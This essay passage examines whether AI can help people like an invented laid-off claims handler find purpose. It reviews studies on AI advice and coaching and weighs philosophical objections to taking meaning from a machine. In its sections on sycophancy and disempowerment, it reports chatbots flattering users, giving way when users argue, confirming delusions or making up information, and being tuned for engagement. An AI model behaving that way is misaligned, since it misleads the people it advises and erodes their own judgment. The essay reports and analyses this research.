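In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes a new Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise not to publish AI-generated work and can choose to avoid AI in research altogether. One member is Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Buzzard is extremely excited about the future of the field, but thinks many of his colleagues are grieving.

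The most common defence of human mathematics is that its purpose was always understanding, not proving theorems. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to stop competing with machines over theorems and to reward judgment, explanation and deep understanding instead. Critics on social media see this as moving the goalposts. Buzzard disagrees, pointing out that mathematicians have long valued results for the understanding they bring. He cites Scholze's complaint that two recent record-breaking results on elliptic curves consisted of equations with no explanation, so nobody really learned anything from them.

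Mathematicians valued understanding, but they also cared a great deal about being first. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) recalls that, long before AI could prove theorems, he announced one on a conference slide and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would do so, but later realised that by claiming the result he had taken the credit and removed anyone's incentive to finish the job, even though they could still have gained understanding from it.

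AI may also become better than people at explaining mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, has predicted that within a few years AI will be superhuman at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Even then, a good explanation would only make understanding easier. People would still have to do the understanding themselves, just as they have to get fit themselves. One survey respondent found discovering new results exciting, but cared more about learning the answers and didn't mind where they came from.

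That attitude would protect a person's reason for doing mathematics, but someone would still have to pay for the years of training it takes to reach the frontier. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, thinks the main danger is that people who would have become experts will no longer want to. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that he wants a good way to explain why society should keep many human experts once it no longer needs them to prove theorems. Chess has never needed such an explanation, because millions of people learn it at home and spectators support the best players. Advanced mathematics has far fewer amateurs and almost no spectators.

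## Can an AI system help a person find a purpose?

A person who loses a career may have plenty of time but no idea what to do with it, like the graphic designer in Scripter's example. Step 5 of the argument says that AI could help her. Helping someone find a purpose can involve five separate jobs:

1. Drawing out what the person cares about.
2. Offering options they hadn't considered.
3. Questioning a choice before they commit themselves.
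4. Turning a broad aim into practical steps.
5. Keeping them to it when their enthusiasm fades.

A friend who is good at one of these may be hopeless at another, and the same could be true of an AI system.

Helen, an invented example, is 51. She handled insurance claims for 24 years, until her employer gave the work to an AI system and laid her off. Her settlement and pension will cover her living costs for life. She sleeps late for a month and repaints the hall. Then she opens a chatbot and types that she doesn't know what to do with herself.

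The chatbot asks what she misses about work. She answers "the people", and when it asks which people, she realises she means the customers, not her colleagues. She liked ringing families after a flood and explaining what would happen next. The chatbot suggests volunteering for an advice charity, training as a mediator, or helping her town prepare for floods, which had never occurred to her.

Helen likes the mediation course because it ends in a qualification. The chatbot reminds her that she said she hated arguments, and asks whether she wants to mediate or just wants something to say when people ask what she does. She chooses flood preparation instead. The chatbot draws up a plan for her to find out which streets flooded last time, write to the council, and visit ten households by the end of the month. Every Sunday it asks how she got on. When she has done nothing for a fortnight, it asks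 whether the plan is too big or she has lost interest.

Today's AI systems can handle every part of a conversation about finding a purpose. It is much less certain that these conversations leave people better off, or that an aim a machine suggested can really be their own.

### How many people ask AI about purpose?

Marc Zao-Sanders, who studies how people use AI, ranked "finding purpose" third among the uses of generative AI in 2025 and 85th in 2026. Conversations like Helen's were probably less common in 2025, and more common in 2026, than those rankings suggest.

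Zao-Sanders uses a method called social listening. He collects public posts in which people describe what they do with AI, sorts them into categories, and ranks the categories by size. In *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI* (2025), he explains that this captures what people feel strongly about. People are probably more likely to write on Reddit about using a chatbot to rethink their life than about using one to fix a spreadsheet. He also explains that the results depend on which sites he searches and include no demographic data.

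The ranks also make small differences look large. The top category in 2025, therapy and companionship, contained only about 4 per cent of the posts, so "finding purpose" can't have contained more than that. Its fall of 82 places was therefore a drop of at most about four percentage points, and it could be much smaller.

The data also changed between the two years. Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026) describes a set of 12,637 uses, about ten times as many as before. Zao-Sanders added LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube to his earlier sources, which were Reddit, Quora and articles. People may be less willing to admit on LinkedIn that they feel lost, because an employer might read it.

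Suppose "finding purpose" fell from 3 per cent of 1,200 posts to 1 per cent of 12,600. Its rank would fall sharply, even though the number of posts about it rose from 36 to 126. Posts like Helen's could also be counted in other categories, such as therapy and companionship, which ranked first again in 2026, or decision-making, which ranked thirteenth. Zao-Sanders warns that year-to-year changes are shifts in emphasis, and that the total number of users is growing.

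AI companies' records are a better guide to how often people have such conversations. Zao-Sanders reports OpenAI's finding that relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9 per cent of messages to ChatGPT. ChatGPT receives about 20 billion messages a week, so that would be some 380 million, though only a fraction would concern purpose.

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6 per cent, people asked what they should do in their own lives rather than for facts. Health and wellness made up 27 per cent of these conversations, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent and personal finance 11 per cent. The remaining categories were personal development, parenting, law, ethics and spirituality.

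The study had no category for purpose, so Helen's conversation might have counted as career advice or personal development. It shows that many people ask AI what to do about part of their life, but it doesn't measure how many ask what their life is for. It does suggest one reason to take AI help seriously: some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. Human coaching is expensive too, and mostly goes to managers and executives.

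### Will it say when an idea is bad?

AI systems are known to be poor at questioning a person's choice because they tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with or praising users when they shouldn't. For example, a sycophantic AI might tell someone that quitting their job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". To check for sycophancy, Anthropic used another copy of Claude to judge whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

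Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of guidance conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Spirituality is probably the category closest to purpose, so that rate is worrying. It may also be the hardest category to grade. Agreeing with a user who says that three coincidences are a sign she should sell her house would be sycophantic, but agreeing with one who says that prayer gives her life direction may only be polite. Anthropic concentrated on relationships, which had more sycophantic conversations in total, and did not explain the rate for spirituality.

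People argued with Claude in 21 per cent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where people argued and 9 per cent of those where they didn't. That is a serious flaw in an adviser, because people are likely to argue hardest for the plans they are most attached to. If Helen had insisted that she'd always dreamed of being a mediator, the chatbot might have dropped doubts she needed to hear.

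Anthropic used these patterns to write practice conversations for training newer models. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other topics too. The researchers made the test demanding by giving the new model the beginning of a real conversation in which an older model had flattered the user, then having it continue as if it had written those replies. But many things change between one model and the next, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the practice conversations. The company was also evaluating its own model, and people checked only a small share of the grades.

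A chatbot that never flatters anyone may still not be good at questioning people's plans. It could be frank with Helen and fail to notice that she hates arguments. To test whether questioning helps, researchers would need to compare people whose plans a chatbot had challenged with people whose plans it had accepted, and none of the trials below did this. Anthropic's separate study of disempowerment covers a related danger, that users let Claude make their judgments for them.

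### People follow the advice but don't feel better for it

The evidence on offering options is better. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 members of the British public. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. The researchers randomly varied the model's instructions, so some people got more concrete advice and some talked to a chatbot that already had information about their circumstances. A comparison group talked to the same model about their hobbies.

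Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice. The chatbot also gave tips to the hobbies group, and 59.5 per cent of them said they had followed those. When the chatbot had information about the person, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Telling it to give more concrete advice made no reliable difference.

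People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake. Of those with the most serious problems, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice. People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which is encouraging because Helen would gain little from suggestions she has already thought of. Less encouragingly, they were also more likely to follow advice from more flattering conversations. The researchers didn't control how surprising or flattering the chatbot was, so neither pattern proves causation.

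The advice was mostly safe. An automatic filter removed potentially harmful replies, and the researchers estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of participants would have seen one without it.

Discussing a personal issue also brought no lasting improvement in wellbeing compared with talking about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on health, mood and wellbeing into a single score. Straight after the conversation, the personal-issue group scored slightly lower than the hobbies group. By the follow-up, the two groups were level, and both were roughly back where they had started.

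This counts against the idea that a single conversation with a chatbot will make someone's life noticeably better, but less against the idea that it could help them find a purpose. Knocking on strangers' doors to talk about drains might make Helen more anxious for the first few weeks while giving her a reason to get up, and a single combined score wouldn't separate the two effects. "Following the advice" is also vague, and the researchers relied on participants' own reports, so someone who took one walk and someone who changed careers could both have said yes.

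### A coach that makes people feel answerable

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested three of the five jobs together: drawing out what people care about, turning it into specific goals, and keeping them to those goals. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to three groups and asked them all to set three career goals for the next month. One group talked for about 22 minutes to "Leon", a career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Another answered written questions on much the same topics, including what gave them energy and what mattered most to them. The third only typed in their goals.

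The researchers analysed the 323 people who came back after two weeks and had paid attention throughout.

| | AI coach | Written questionnaire | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards goals (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.02 |
| How specific the goals were (0–4) | 2.04 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Goals unrelated to career | 40% | 11% | 13% |

People who used the AI coach reported more progress than people with no support, by 0.33 of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the coach would have reported more progress about 59 per cent of the time. The difference between the coach and the questionnaire was only 0.08 of a standard deviation, small enough to be due to chance.

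The results may overstate how well the questionnaire worked. It took at least 20 minutes, and 53 of the 84 people who gave up during the first session were in the questionnaire group, so those who stayed may have been unusually determined. Still, five written questions did nearly as well as the AI, which weakens the case that AI will transform the search for purpose.

Leon's clearest advantage was that people who had talked to it felt more accountable for their progress than the questionnaire group did, by 0.43 of a standard deviation. People who felt more accountable also tended to make more progress. Schimpf and colleagues estimate that greater accountability added 0.15 points to the coach group's progress compared with the questionnaire group's. But the whole difference between those groups was 0.11 points, and the trial couldn't confirm that the coach group made more progress. The feeling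 of accountability may also wear off, since its average across the three groups fell from 3.51 to 3.13 out of 7 over the two weeks.

The researchers also measured self-concordance, which is how far a goal expresses a person's own interests and values and not outside pressure. Each person rated four reasons for pursuing each goal from 1 to 5, and the score was:

Self-concordance = (intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external)

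Helen's intrinsic reason is that she enjoys talking to families about floods, and her identified reason is that she thinks it's important. Her introjected reason is that she would feel guilty doing nothing, and her external reason is that her sister keeps telling her to find something to do. If she rated these 5, 4, 2 and 1, her score would be 6 on a scale from −8 to 8.

Neither the coach nor the questionnaire raised self-concordance. For someone looking for a purpose, this is the trial's most important result, because Leon made people feel more accountable for their goals without making the goals any more their own. If Helen had signed up for the mediation course for the wrong reasons, a coach like this might have helped her finish it.

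Schimpf and colleagues suggest that there was little room for improvement because everyone chose their own goals, and that two weeks may be too short for self-concordance to matter. Both explanations are plausible. Helen's situation is different because she has no goal to improve.

Leon had instructions to coach people on their careers but to follow their lead if something else mattered more, and 40 per cent of the goals it helped people set had nothing to do with their career. More hopefully, people in the coach's group with at least one such goal had higher self-concordance than people with none. The conversation may have uncovered what these people cared about, but they might have chosen more personal goals without any help.

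Unlike a form, a conversation can follow up on a short answer. *Optimizing Students' Mental Health and Academic Performance*, a proposal for an AI version of a set of writing exercises called life crafting, points out that the written version can't respond when a student writes very little. Students who wrote more also benefited more. A form would have recorded Helen's answer, "the people", without asking her to say more. Leon's follow-up questions probably explain why its users set much more specific goals than people who used the questionnaire, but Leon's users didn't make clearly more progress.

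Other systems are designed to fit the same three jobs into people's routines. *GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes a coach that asks students about their values, helps them set goals, and puts reminders in their Google Calendar. Thirty undergraduates used it for a week, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the coach helped.

Students don't seem to let an AI coach run their lives, although a coach that reminds and encourages people could end up doing so. Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, studied a week of conversations between 38 students and an AI coach. The students accepted a suggestion unchanged in 4.9 per cent of their messages and changed or rejected one in 5.8 per cent. They took the initiative in 20.8 per cent, for example by deciding on the next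 step themselves. One student told the coach that finishing by nine o'clock was unrealistic and put too much pressure on them. But the students were mostly managing deadlines and exercise, which they already knew they wanted to do. Helen might be easier to steer, because she doesn't yet know what she wants.

### The Flourish app

Helen might do better with a little help every few days than with a single long conversation. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested something like this in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, with 486 undergraduates at three American institutions in the autumn of 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an app called Flourish for six weeks, while the rest went on a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the student is feeling and suggests something small to do, such as writing down three good things, paying a friend a compliment or going for a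 walk. The app also awards badges and counts how many days in a row the student has used it.

This study mostly tests whether an app can suggest options and help people persist, though the options are short activities rather than life goals. Students had to use the app twice a week and used it on an average of 3.5 days a week.

By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive emotions than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience grew more. Mindfulness and flourishing declined in the waiting-list group but held steady among students with the app. Most of these differences between the groups' trends were very small, and several barely reached statistical significance. The app had no measurable effect on negative emotions, depression, anxiety or stress.

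The trial's main weakness is that it compared the app with a waiting list. Students who have just received a wellbeing app may give higher ratings because they expect to feel better or want to please the researchers, while students on a waiting list have no such reason. Cachia and colleagues accept that some of the benefit may have come from taking part in something rather than from what the app does.

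The advantage can disappear in a fairer comparison. In another American trial, 1,345 people received either a self-help chatbot on WhatsApp or links to ordinary online wellness resources. After a month, wellbeing had risen by 0.26 standard deviations in the chatbot group and 0.24 in the other group.

Two of the six people who wrote the Flourish study work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who have no stake in the company, recruited the students and collected the data. That offers some protection against bias, but it doesn't solve the problem with the comparison group.

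The trial's closest measure of meaning was its flourishing score, which also covers engagement, relationships and self-acceptance. A student who made two new friends could therefore maintain her score without finding her life any more meaningful.

### Can a chatbot make life feel more meaningful?

At least one experiment did measure meaning in life separately. In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne, Salecha and colleagues randomly assigned 2,922 people to one of four specially designed chatbots or to a control chatbot. One asked people to reflect on what gives their life meaning, including the people, roles and commitments that matter to them. Another helped them retell their life as a hero's journey, including their challenges and strengths. The other two had them savour a good experience or express gratitude to a friend or relative.

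All four chatbots increased people's sense of meaning in the short term. They also improved mood and life satisfaction and reduced anxiety. Because the comparison group also talked to a chatbot, this is stronger evidence than a comparison with people on a waiting list would be. The chatbots also made people more interested in seeing a human therapist, including some who had been unwilling to see one.

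This is the best evidence that AI can help by drawing out what a person cares about. But savouring a good memory also raised people's sense of meaning, so the benefit may not depend on thinking about purpose. A father who spends ten minutes describing his daughters may rate his life as more meaningful because he has remembered something he already had. Helen's difficulty is that she has lost her job. The same questions might remind her how much else she has, or make her miss the job more.

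Feeling a sense of meaning just after a conversation is also different from having a lasting purpose. Other research has the same limit. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and wellbeing, concludes that positive psychology exercises delivered by AI produce some short-term improvements.

Some measures also seem more relevant to purpose than they are. *An Exploratory Study of Chatbot-Based Mindfulness for Mental Health Support* compared two chatbots, one focused on mindfulness and the other on values, with simple check-ins. Both chatbots improved wellbeing through the mindfulness-to-meaning pathway, a theory in which people learn to step back from their experience and then interpret it more constructively. That could help Helen cope with losing her job, but it doesn't show whether she has found anything to do next.

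Drawing out someone's values can also change them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people spent up to ten minutes talking with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told to act as a thinking partner. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus, which in the study's theory of values means caring relatively more about values such as achievement and independence, and less about values such as tradition and other people's welfare.

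A chatbot can have this effect without recommending anything, through which considerations it raises and how much attention it gives each one. After talking to one of these systems, Helen might be a little keener on the qualification and a little less interested in her neighbours' cellars. Human advisers influence people in the same way, and simply asking people about their values can change their answers. But human advisers differ from one another, while a few AI systems talk to hundreds of millions of people and could push many of them in the same direction.

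The shift was temporary, so it matters most if someone makes a big decision right after the conversation. Helen could protect herself by waiting a few days, and by writing down what she misses about work before she opens the chatbot. Zao-Sanders makes a similar point in his Harvard Business Review article, where he says that AI answers are so easy to get that people ask before they have worked out what they want.

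### What a trial for Helen would look like

None of these trials specifically recruited people whose work had been automated. Schimpf and colleagues accepted only people with jobs, and the Flourish trial used students, who have timetables and exams. The British sample may have included a few people in Helen's position, but Luettgau and colleagues didn't report their results separately.

This could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. An employed person already has a manager and deadlines, so feeling answerable to a chatbot may add little. Helen has neither, and a message every Sunday might be the only regular commitment in her week. But nothing happens if she ignores it. The unemployed villagers of Marienthal stopped using a free library, and a chatbot is at least as easy to give up.

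The age of the models is another reason for caution. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the Flourish trial took place later that year. Newer systems are far more capable and could probably suggest better options and write better plans. It's less clear that they would make people happier, since the advice in the British trial was already good enough that most people said they had followed it.

All the trials were also short. The goal-setting trial lasted two weeks, the advice trial up to three, and the Flourish trial six. Helen might need a year to find out whether she cares about flood preparation or was just glad to be busy.

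A better trial would recruit several hundred people who had lost their jobs to automation but had a secure income. Researchers would randomly assign them to an AI coach, the same questions on paper, or a human adviser. They would measure participants' purpose and self-concordance, and how they were spending their time, at the start and after a year. Halfway through, they could switch the coach off to see who kept up their activities without it.

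## Can meaning be outsourced to a machine?

Suppose the trial went well, and after a year with the AI coach Helen had a strong sense of purpose and was still helping her neighbours prepare for floods. A critic could object that the purpose isn't really hers, because a machine suggested it. The trial's questionnaires couldn't settle this, since they would measure how purposeful she felt, not whether the source of her purpose matters.

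The criticism can mean at least four things:

- **Choice:** nobody else can decide what a person should live for.
- **Understanding:** someone who takes up an aim on another's word doesn't grasp why it's worthwhile.
- **Distortion:** an outside source may replace what a person cares about with something simpler.
- **Relationship:** lives have meaning because people matter to one another, and a chatbot may not be someone to whom anyone can matter.

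If nobody can choose for another person, no improvement in AI will change that. But better design might prevent distortion, so it makes sense to test each objection separately.

### Choosing an adviser

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) describes a student who asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and his father was inclined to collaborate. The student wanted to avenge his brother by joining the Free French forces in England, but his mother lived only for him, and his leaving would plunge her into despair. He was certain to help her if he stayed, but if he left he might help a whole nation, get stuck in a Spanish camp, or spend the war filling in forms.

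Sartre argued that nothing could settle this for the student. He could follow the Christian rule to love his neighbour, but that could mean his mother or his fellow fighters. He could follow Immanuel Kant's rule never to treat people merely as means, but whichever side he chose, he risked treating the other that way. The student decided to trust his feelings and stay with his mother if he loved her enough. Sartre replied that the student could prove he loved her that much only by staying.

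Asking for advice wouldn't free the student from the choice either. Some priests supported the Resistance and others collaborated, so by picking a priest he would largely be picking the advice. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

If this is right, a machine can't take the choice away from Helen, because she decides whether to open the chatbot and whether to do what it suggests. The argument therefore doesn't show that asking an AI is worse than asking a priest, but it does show that she would be fooling herself if she said "the AI told me to" as though that made the AI responsible for her decision.

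Sartre also claimed that people already know, more or less, what their adviser will say. That fits a priest with well-known politics better than a chatbot. Flood preparation had never occurred to Helen, and many people use whichever assistant came with their phone. But chatbots tend to agree with their users, so people may choose the advice by how they word the question. A sycophantic chatbot might tell the student to stay if he wrote mostly about his mother's grief, and to go if he wrote mostly about his brother.

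The student's dilemma is also unusually hard. An adviser who knew how many volunteers ended up in offices could have helped him without making the decision for him. Most people who wonder what to do with their lives lack facts like this, and an AI system can often supply them.

### Taking someone's word for it

Even if Helen makes the choice herself, she might not understand the reasons for it. In *Moral Testimony*, the philosopher Alison Hills (2013) gives the example of someone wondering whether it's wrong to eat meat. Few people would object if he trusted a friend about whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd for him to decide that eating meat is wrong just because his friend says so. In *The puzzle of pure moral deference*, Sarah McGrath (2009) regards this oddness as a "datum", a fact that a theory of morality should explain.

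Hills explains it by saying that a person who defers may gain moral knowledge but not moral understanding, which consists of six abilities. Suppose Helen should help her neighbours prepare for floods because frightened families cope better when someone explains what will happen next. To understand why she should do this, she must be able to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of it;
2. explain it in her own words;
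3. work out from the reason that she should help;
4. reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as families who have had a house fire;
5. give the reason when she knows only the conclusion;
6. give the right reason in the similar case too.

People usually have to practise these abilities, as they do swimming. Hills also thinks understanding affects how much credit a person deserves. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because someone told him to, he does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

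The same unease can arise even when choosing a purpose isn't a moral question. A pensioner who takes up the cello may not be doing anything right or wrong, but if she said she was learning it only because an app had told her it was worthwhile, her friends would probably think something was missing.

David Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, argues that deferring to someone else's moral judgment may be admirable and even morally required. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, and following someone who is more likely to judge correctly reduces that risk. A doctor who knows she tends to give up on elderly patients too early should perhaps follow a wiser colleague, even when she can't see why the colleague is right.

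Deference works best when a mistake would wrong someone else and the adviser is clearly the better judge. If Helen has to tell a family whether to leave their house, she should follow the emergency services. But when she decides whether flood work is worth ten years of her life, she has evidence about herself that the chatbot lacks. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that much of the unease about moral deference has a similar source, because deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than you are seems suspicious on any subject.

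In a version of the paper titled *Moral Deference*, Enoch explains the unease differently. Moral judgments often go with emotions about particular people and things, not about "whatever is right" in general. A man who visits a friend in hospital because he is worried about her differs from one who visits because he has learned that visiting is right. Likewise, if Helen wants to do whatever is meaningful and the chatbot tells her that flood preparation is meaningful, she cares about meaning but not yet about floods, though she might come to care about them after a few visits.

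Hills accepts that trusting someone could be a first step towards making good judgments of one's own. She also agrees that children may defer to others, and that some adults should if their own judgment is biased enough. She claims that deferring usually falls short of an ideal, not that it's always wrong.

Helen can also ask a chatbot to explain its advice, disagree, and ask again for as long as she likes. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from what others tell them when the exchange is cooperative and they don't mainly defer. So this objection applies to people who ask an AI only for the answer, but much less to those who work through the reasons with it.

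Still, an explanation may not be enough. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* criticises Hills for not accounting for the importance of first-hand experience. Helen could pass all six of Hills's tests at her kitchen table and still not fully grasp why the work matters until she stands in someone's wet living room.

### When a target replaces what it stands for

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they followed the step count because it was clearer than anything else they cared about, not because they had decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

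He calls this value capture, and defines it by three conditions:

1. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings offer an explicit version of a value, which is usually simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
3. They adopt that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

Nguyen's main example is choosing an American law school. Applicants used to read about each school's mission, visit, and ask themselves what they wanted from a legal education. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that once *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, most applicants seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked one.

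Nguyen thinks such values harm people by fitting them badly. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to climb ever harder routes, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant routes and trying to climb them with control, and he came home happy and rested. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people learn what to value by trying out a goal and noticing whether it leaves them interested or bored. Someone whose values have been captured stops adjusting their goals in this way.

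Helen's plan to visit ten households by the end of the month could have the same effect. Suppose that in the ninth house a widower wants to talk for an hour about the night of the flood. If the chatbot is going to ask on Sunday how many visits she made, she may leave after ten minutes to fit in the tenth. She would still say that she cares about frightened families, but she would be deciding what to do based on the number of visits. Nguyen calls this application capture. He doesn't object to a target that people regularly check against what they care about and drop if it gets in the way.

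In some ways a chatbot is less likely than a Fitbit to capture people's values. Nguyen thinks institutional measures fit individuals badly because large organisations need to apply the same measure everywhere. A Fitbit can't measure how much someone enjoyed a walk, but if Helen tells a chatbot that the target is spoiling her visits, it can suggest a different one.

But words can simplify people's values too. In a podcast interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says the simplified version is "typically" a number, which implies that it isn't always one. A chatbot might sum up Helen's 24 years in insurance by calling her a natural helper. If she then judged every plan by how much it helped people, she might forget that she also enjoyed working out what caused the damage. A neat summary can also be too convincing. Nguyen describes evidence that people are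 more willing to believe a claim when it is easy to take in, even if the only difference is a more legible font. A chatbot's tidy account of Helen's life might therefore seem truer to her than her own confused feelings about it.

### Mattering to someone

One of the suicidal prisoners Frankl described had a reason to go on living because a child was waiting for him abroad and needed him in particular. An objector could say that meaning comes from being needed like this, and that a chatbot can't provide it because nothing depends on whether the chatbot sees Helen again. Even Sartre, who insisted that people choose alone, thought they need other people's recognition to be anything or to know the truth about themselves.

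The objection also has a religious form, in which purpose comes from God rather than from within. Sartre compared the traditional idea of God to a craftsman making a paper-knife, who knows what the knife is for before he makes it. He thought that people have no maker, and so no purpose until they choose one. Christians reject the premise that people have no maker, and understand a vocation as a call from the God who made them and loves them. A chatbot neither made them nor loves them, so on this view its suggestions can't be a calling, although they might help someone recognise one.

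Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* is an encyclical, or formal papal letter, on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The earlier letter defended workers during the upheaval of industrialisation, so the date suggests that he sees AI as a comparable challenge. Catholic teaching connects purpose closely with other people. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council taught that people can fully find themselves only by sincerely giving themselves to others.

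None of this rules out getting advice from a machine. Helen can matter to the families the chatbot suggested she visit, even if she doesn't matter to the chatbot. In the same way, a leaflet about volunteering leads some readers to people who care about them.

The objection is much stronger when the AI is what someone lives for. Nobody knows whether any AI system has experiences. If today's systems don't, a man who lives for a chatbot is devoted to something that can't benefit from his devotion or miss him when he stops. The objection would be weaker if a future system did have experiences.

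Helen might also lose something by asking the chatbot instead of a friend, even if the chatbot's advice was better. A friend who spends an evening talking with Helen about what to do next shows that she cares, and might come along on the first visit. But someone with no friend to ask doesn't lose this by asking a chatbot, and might get a suggestion that helps them make one.

### People have always had help

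The best reply to all four objections is that almost nobody would have a purpose if it had to come entirely from within, because hardly anyone finds one alone. Parents take their children to church or to football practice, a teacher tells a shy girl that she is good at chemistry, and a friend drags someone to a choir rehearsal.

Most of the critics accept this. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* says that deference seems to be a necessary part of moral education. Nguyen writes that a friend taught him to hear what was thrilling in jazz, and that he then developed his own taste for it. He doesn't count this as value capture, because he adapted what she taught him. He thinks she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had still valued exactly the same things she did.

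The reply shows that getting outside help with finding a purpose isn't itself a fault. But some sources of help are worse than others, since cult leaders and domineering parents also give people purposes, and AI might still be worse than most.

One reason is that a single AI system advises so many people. A teacher who thinks every clever child should study law may influence a few hundred pupils, and the teacher next door may prefer engineering. If ten million people asked the same chatbot what to do with their lives, and it swayed one in a hundred towards the same kind of aim, it would have influenced 100,000 people. Religions have reached more people than that with a single scripture, but believers have argued about its meaning for centuries, often in public. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so the company that runs it may be the only one able to see the pattern.

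Companies also have a commercial motive to keep people using their chatbots. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI optimised GPT-4o to keep users engaged, which led to flattering models. Someone who found a purpose and spent her evenings at the town hall might use a chatbot less. Human advisers have interests too, since coaches charge by the session and churches need members. But unlike a coach, a company can test many versions of its chatbot to see which one people return to most often.

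A chatbot also has no stake in what happens. If a father pushes his son into medicine and the son is miserable, the father has to watch that for years, which gives him a reason to admit he was wrong. A chatbot has no such reason, and it may never find out how things went. But having a stake doesn't make someone a good judge. The mother of Sartre's student had more to lose than anyone, and would have struggled to advise him fairly. People sometimes confide in strangers because a stranger doesn't want anything from them.

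These differences mostly concern how companies build and run AI systems, so they don't show that a machine could never help. But they are a reason to trust a commercial chatbot less than its fluent, patient manner suggests.

### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

People do sometimes let an AI system judge for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The study treats disempowerment as a matter of degree, and counts people as disempowered when they:

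1. hold false beliefs about the world;
2. judge what is good or important in ways that don't reflect what they really care about;
3. act in ways that go against their values.

Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead her about which other jobs would suit her. It might lead her to give more weight to titles and pay when she really values creative work. Or it might write a cover letter that leaves out what motivates her, and she might send it unchanged.

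A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these harms. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set that people also rated, more than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of theirs, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

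| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. The rates also depended heavily on the subject. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Anthropic's chart shows less than 1 per cent for education and careers. Helen's conversation could fall under either heading.

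Even rare events happen often when so many people use AI. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 with severe potential for distorted value judgments, if such conversations were as common as they are with Claude.

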